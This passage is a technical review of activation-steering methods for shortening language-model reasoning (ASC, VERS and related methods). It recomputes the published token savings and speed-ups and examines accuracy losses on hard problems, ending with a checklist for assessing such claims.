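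The sweep shows that 0.275 was a good choice for this model and dataset. It supports the theory less strongly, because the calculated value depends on the budget ε, and nothing in the derivation connects a budget of 0.001 with a loss of accuracy. In the worked example, halving ε lowers the exact limit from 0.29 to 0.21, and doubling it raises the limit to 0.41. Azizi and colleagues do not explain how they chose 0.001. If they had chosen 0.002, the calculated strength would probably have been well past the point where accuracy falls.

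The rule therefore replaces the choice of γ with a choice of ε. This is still useful if one budget suits many models, since a good γ for one model can be a bad one for another. For example, a strength of 0.5 badly damages the 7B model's accuracy, but QwQ-32B kept its accuracy at that setting. Azizi and colleagues used a budget of 0.001 for three models, which is some evidence that it works across models, though they published a sweep for only one of them.

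### A retest on another model

Sun and colleagues tested the rule on a fourth model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, with the same budget of 0.001. Steering at the calculated strength had almost no effect. Over three runs, average reasoning length rose by about 0.6% on both MATH500 (from 6,675 tokens to 6,715) and CodeMMLU, a set of multiple-choice programming questions (from 4,324 to 4,349). Sun and colleagues also report essentially no change in length or accuracy on GSM8K or on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and call the calculated strength "overly conservative".

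Sun and colleagues used a newer model than Azizi and colleagues and built the vector from different pairs. They took the longest 5% of the model's correct GSM8K responses and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite them concisely, whereas Azizi and colleagues drew questions at random and had GPT-4o solve them independently. A rewrite follows the original solution more closely, so the two sides of a pair may differ less, and the vector may contain less of whatever shortened the reasoning in the original experiments. Sun and colleagues steered three-quarters of the way up the network, which is the same relative depth as layer 21 in the 28-layer Qwen model but lower than the layer Azizi and colleagues chose for QwQ-32B.

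They did not try larger strengths with this vector, so the retest doesn't show whether γ was too small or the vector would not have worked at any strength. Sun and colleagues' broader results somewhat support the second explanation. Two other methods that steer at a single layer also barely shortened reasoning in their tests, and the weight edits that did shorten it were spread over many layers. But they applied those two methods a third of the way up the network, in the earlier layers that Azizi and colleagues avoid, and Vitenko shortened the reasoning of Qwen3 models with a single vector at one layer. It seems more likely that γ was too small, particularly because the bound can greatly overstate the change, but only a sweep of strengths on Qwen3-4B-Thinking could confirm this.

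The model's traces can be shorter. The best version of Sun and colleagues' weight edits cut them to 4,045 tokens on MATH500, but this probably lowered accuracy somewhat. That version averaged 77.3% accuracy over the four benchmarks, while a variant that left MATH500 traces at 6,389 tokens averaged 88.0%.

Whatever the cause, the retest shows that the calculated strength is not reliable enough to use without a check. Testing it and a few nearby strengths on held-out questions would show whether the vector has any effect and where accuracy starts to fall.

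### Limiting the change while learning the vector

In the 2026 version of ASC, Azizi and colleagues apply the KL limit while learning the vector. The limit defines a trust region, the area an optimizer may search. This trust region is differentiable, so the optimizer can compute how a small change to each number in the vector would alter the KL divergence, and adjust the vector to stay within the budget.

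If a 2025 vector changed the predictions a lot for each token saved, the only remedy was to steer less. The optimizer can instead search for a direction that favours concise solutions more strongly at the same KL divergence. It can also use the KL divergence of the model's actual predictions, which would avoid having to estimate $a$ and $L$ or rely on the loose worst-case bound.

A limit enforced on 100 training pairs may not hold on new questions, because those questions may produce activations that none of the pairs did. The limit also restricts only how much the vector changes the model's predictions, so a vector can stay within the limit and still lower accuracy.

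## Checking that tokens were saved and accuracy was kept

A KL limit can't guarantee accuracy, so ASC has to be judged by test results. Azizi and colleagues tested the 2025 version on three models and two sets of questions, and compared it with several other methods, including Chain of Draft, the prompt that limits each reasoning step to five words. Each cell below gives the accuracy and the average number of tokens.

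| Model and questions | No steering | Chain of Draft | ASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 88.8%, 3,984 | 88.2%, 1,852 | 89.0%, 1,543 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 88.6%, 1,080 | 87.9%, 550 | 88.6%, 536 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, MATH500 | 89.2%, 3,554 | 88.8%, 3,028 | 89.2%, 2,353 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 89.1%, 2,610 | 89.1%, 914 | 89.3%, 850 |
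| QwQ-32B, MATH500 | 93.8%, 4,508 | 93.8%, 3,400 | 94.2%, 2,222 |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 96.5%, 1,530 | 96.2%, 1,116 | 96.4%, 830 |

ASC gave the shortest output in every row, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.1 points. The six cuts average 52%. The largest was 67.43%, for the 8B model on GSM8K, where the average output fell from 2,610 tokens to 850. The smallest was 33.8%, for the same model on MATH500.

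Chain of Draft, a prompting method, did almost as well as ASC where ASC made its largest cut. It reduced the 8B model's output on GSM8K by 65.0%, to 914 tokens, and it needs no example pairs or access to the model's activations. MATH500 gives better evidence for steering because ASC's advantage is clearer there, particularly for QwQ-32B, which used 3,400 tokens with the prompt and 2,222 with steering.

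Much of what ASC removes is repetition. In the QwQ-32B example about a product of 288, steering cut the response from 1,761 tokens to 788. With or without steering, the model finds 16 and 18 using the quadratic formula. The unsteered model then multiplies 16 by 18 several more times, factors the equation, estimates the answer from the square root of 288, and lists products of even numbers from 10 × 12 upwards. The steered model stops after one recheck and one second method. Both versions solve the whole problem again after giving the final answer, so steering doesn't remove all the repetition. Both answers are correct, so we can't tell from this example how often steering removes a check that the model needed.

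### Checking the arithmetic

Two of the reported figures don't match the table. Azizi and colleagues report a 61.2% cut in tokens for the 8B model, but that model's cuts were 33.8% and 67.4%. The 61.2% cut was for the 7B model on MATH500, where the average fell from 3,984 tokens to 1,543.

Azizi and colleagues also report that ASC made the 8B model 2.73 times as fast on MATH500, measured on an Nvidia A6000. That model wrote only 3,554/2,353 ≈ 1.5 times as many tokens without steering as with it, so steering would also have had to cut the time per token by 45%. Later tokens do take longer to generate, but not by enough to explain the gap. By the A100 figures that they quote, halving the length of a long sequence makes generating it only about 1.7 times as fast. The 7B model's token ratio is 3,984/1,543 ≈ 2.6, much closer to 2.73, so they may have confused the two models in both places.

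The accuracy figures are also less precise than they look. For a model that gets 89% of 500 questions right, one standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.89 \times 0.11}{500}} \approx 0.014$$

or 1.4 percentage points. A difference of 0.2 points on MATH500 is a single question. Azizi and colleagues describe a rise of 0.2 points on GSM8K and one of 0.4 points on MATH500 as improvements, but these amount to about three questions and two questions. Accuracy can vary by more than that with no change to the model. When Vitenko ran Qwen3-1.7B twice without steering on the same 400 problems, with four answers to each problem, it scored 90.2% and 91.4%.

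Across the six comparisons, accuracy rose by an average of 0.1 points, with a standard error of about 0.6 points assuming all the runs are independent. A general loss of two points is therefore unlikely, though one model could have lost that much, or all of them could have lost accuracy on the hardest questions.

The test questions may also include the 50 used to build each vector. The scores suggest that the MATH500 test included them. All 15 MATH500 accuracies in the main results are multiples of 0.2%, as they would be if the model answered all 500 questions once. Excluding the 50 would leave 450 questions, and with one answer per question, no number of correct answers out of 450 rounds to the reported 88.8% or 89.0%, while 444 and 445 out of 500 give exactly those scores. The overlap probably matters little, because the GSM8K vector also worked well on MATH500. GSM8K has a separate training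 set, but Azizi and colleagues don't state whether they drew their GSM8K questions from it.

### The 2026 results

Azizi and colleagues report that the 2026 version, which uses a learned vector, cuts tokens by up to 69.4% while maintaining accuracy. They tested models with 1.5, 7, 8 and 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks. Four cover mathematics: MATH500, GSM8K, GSM8K-Hard (GSM8K problems with larger numbers) and AQuA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra problems). The fifth, LiveCodeBench, tests programming.

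The 69.4% is again a maximum, taken from up to 20 combinations of four model sizes and five benchmarks. In 2025 the largest cut was twice the smallest, so the maximum is a poor guide to what a user should expect. Azizi and colleagues also report a 2.7-fold speed-up for an 8B model on MATH500, almost the same as in 2025. If time is roughly proportional to length, that speed-up would require a cut of about 63%, far more than the 33.8% that the 2025 vector achieved on its 8B model.

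### A stricter test of similar vectors

In November 2026, Vitenko published a more careful test of steering for shorter reasoning, but it did not include ASC, so the results apply to ASC only by analogy. Sun and colleagues retested ASC, but it hardly changed their model's output, so their results can't show how much accuracy a model loses when its reasoning is shortened.

Vitenko tested two vectors in Qwen3-1.7B. The first, built from 297 correct traces, is the average activation just before an ordinary paragraph minus the average just before a paragraph that begins with "Wait". Unlike the 2025 ASC vector, it compares moments within the model's own traces.

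The second is the VERS vector, which comes from two further models that translate activations into text and back. One reads an activation and writes a description of it, ending with a prediction of what comes next in the text. The other turns a description into an activation. Vitenko chose a single correct trace and took 35 points where the model was about to express doubt. In each description, Vitenko replaced the prediction of doubt with one in which the solution simply continues. If $\delta_i$ is the activation rebuilt from the edited description minus the one rebuilt from the original, the vector is

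$$N = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{35} \delta_i / \lVert \delta_i \rVert}{\left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{35} \delta_i / \lVert \delta_i \rVert \right\rVert}$$

Each difference is scaled to length 1, so no single point dominates, and the result also has length 1. During generation, Vitenko adds it only at paragraph breaks, starting at the 256th token:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert N$$

At the usual strength of α = 1, the added vector has the same length as the activation. This is a large change, but it happens only at paragraph breaks, which make up 3% to 5% of the tokens, whereas ASC steers at every token.

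Vitenko's design avoids most of the problems in the 2025 ASC results. Vitenko chose the steering strengths on separate questions and did not change them afterwards. The model answered each test question four times, and answers that hit the token limit counted as wrong. Vitenko then resampled the questions to get a 95% interval for each change in accuracy. A method passes only if its whole interval lies above −2 points, a tolerance Vitenko set before testing.

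There were two controls. Three random vectors, with the same length and schedule as the VERS vector, showed whether any large push would shorten the output. A prompt that began "Solve concisely" and told the model not to repeat itself showed whether steering was better than simply asking. These are the results on MATH500, where the unsteered model scored 91.15% with an average of 5,602 tokens:

| Method | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
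|---|---|---|
| VERS vector | −31.3% | −3.05 (−4.40 to −1.70) |
| Difference-of-means vector | −20.1% | −1.45 (−2.60 to −0.35) |
| Concision prompt | −23.9% | −1.75 (−3.05 to −0.45) |
| Random vectors | +5.2% to +7.6% | 0.00 to +0.35 |

The random vectors made the output longer, so the savings depend on the steering vector's direction. The two steering vectors and the prompt all reduced accuracy somewhat, and none passed the check. The prompt saved slightly more tokens than the difference-of-means vector for a similar loss of accuracy.

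These results are consistent with the 2025 ASC results. A loss of 1.45 points is about seven questions in 500, which could easily go undetected in a single run. We can't tell from the published scores whether ASC lowered accuracy on MATH500 by that much or not at all.

Steering did better on easier questions. On all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, the VERS vector saved 45.8% of tokens and changed accuracy by −0.82 points (interval −1.42 to −0.21), so it passed. The prompt saved 34.9% of tokens with almost no change in accuracy. On a harder subset of 322 questions, the prompt raised accuracy by 2.64 points, while steering made no clear difference.

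### Where the accuracy goes

The average loss on MATH500 doesn't show how much more accuracy fell on hard questions than on easy ones. From level 1 (easiest) to level 5 (hardest), the VERS vector changed accuracy by 0.0, −0.8, −1.0, −2.0 and −8.2 points. Level 5 makes up about a quarter of the questions but about 70% of the total loss. It also had the smallest token saving, 24.8%. Azizi and colleagues give no breakdown by level, so their results could have a similar pattern.

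Vitenko then tested the method on 128 math competition problems, generating eight answers to each. For the larger models, Vitenko converted the 1.7B model's vector with a fitted linear map and chose a new steering strength for each model.

| Model | Accuracy without steering | Change with VERS, in points | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.0% | −7.0 | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.7% | −3.2 | 11.1% |
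| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 76.6% | −5.4 | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 83.4% | −5.6 | 22.5% |

Every model lost accuracy, and most saved much less than on ordinary MATH problems. Larger models did not reliably lose less. On 400 ordinary problems, the three larger models lost less than a point of accuracy while saving 30% to 35% of tokens. But they solved at least 97.8% of those problems without steering, so that test was too easy to show whether steering harms reasoning on problems that a model finds difficult.

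The likely explanation is that hard problems need more of their checks, though Vitenko's tests don't separate this from other effects of steering. Vitenko tried to protect the useful checks with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activation at each paragraph break and predicts whether an error-correcting check comes next. Steering paused whenever the probe predicted one. This saved 20.1% of tokens and kept no more accuracy than pausing equally often at random, which saved 29.5%. Useful checks are so rare that most pauses allowed unnecessary ones.

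Other methods also lost accuracy. Vitenko compared several with Qwen3-1.7B on the 400 ordinary MATH problems:

| Method | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| VERS, full strength | 32.2% | −3.12 (−4.62 to −1.69) |
| VERS, half strength | 29.8% | −1.62 (−3.00 to −0.31) |
| SEAL, default strength | 16.4% | −1.06 (−2.38 to +0.25) |
| DEER (early stopping) | 37.6% | −2.94 (−4.75 to −1.31) |
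| Ban on words of doubt | 30.5% | −5.06 (−7.00 to −3.25) |

None of these passed the 2-point tolerance. SEAL may have lost no accuracy, since its interval includes zero, but it saved only half as many tokens as VERS. In the 2025 ASC comparison, SEAL cut the 7B model's output on MATH500 by 33% and DEER cut it by 46%, both with slightly higher accuracy than the unsteered model. The methods may suit that model better, or there may have been a loss that didn't show up in the single run.

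It is also easy to undercount the tokens that early stopping uses, because methods such as DEER generate trial answers and then discard them. Vitenko counts those tokens, as do Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, an audit of these methods on five reasoning models. On programming problems, where a complete answer averages about 600 tokens, they left out the methods that need full trial answers because those methods would have used too much compute. They also excluded ASC because it changes the reasoning instead of choosing where to cut it off. They found that a model can continue reasoning in its final answer after a method has ended the reasoning trace, and that some correct answers came with weaker supporting reasoning.

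Steering can change the text in ways that accuracy and token counts don't measure. With steering at full strength on the competition problems, Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese in 37% of its responses. A count of English words such as "Wait" would miss any doubt expressed in Chinese.

To check whether steered traces still read as clear solutions, Vitenko had another language model judge 200 pairs of traces from MATH500, without telling it which were steered. The model accepted 85.0% of the unsteered traces and 83.5% of the steered ones as worked examples for a student, a difference well within the margin of error. On level 5 problems the rates were 75.0% and 67.5%, but from only 40 pairs. The test included only traces with correct answers, so it didn't cover solutions that steering had made wrong.

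### A checklist for similar claims

These cases suggest several checks for any claim that a method shortens reasoning without losing accuracy:

- Recalculate the percentages from the token counts. If the speed-up is much larger than the token ratio, look for an error.
- Look up the smallest saving as well as the largest, and compare both with a prompt that asks for brevity.
- Work out how large a loss the test could miss. Several answers per question and a confidence interval make small losses visible.
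- Make sure that the test excludes the questions used to build the vector or choose its strength.
- Find the results for the hardest questions, including some that the model often gets wrong without steering.
- Count all the tokens, including trial answers and reasoning in the final answer. Measure time as well, because a method can add computation of its own, as FlowSteer does.
- Read some complete responses, both right and wrong, for changes of language, loops and missing steps.
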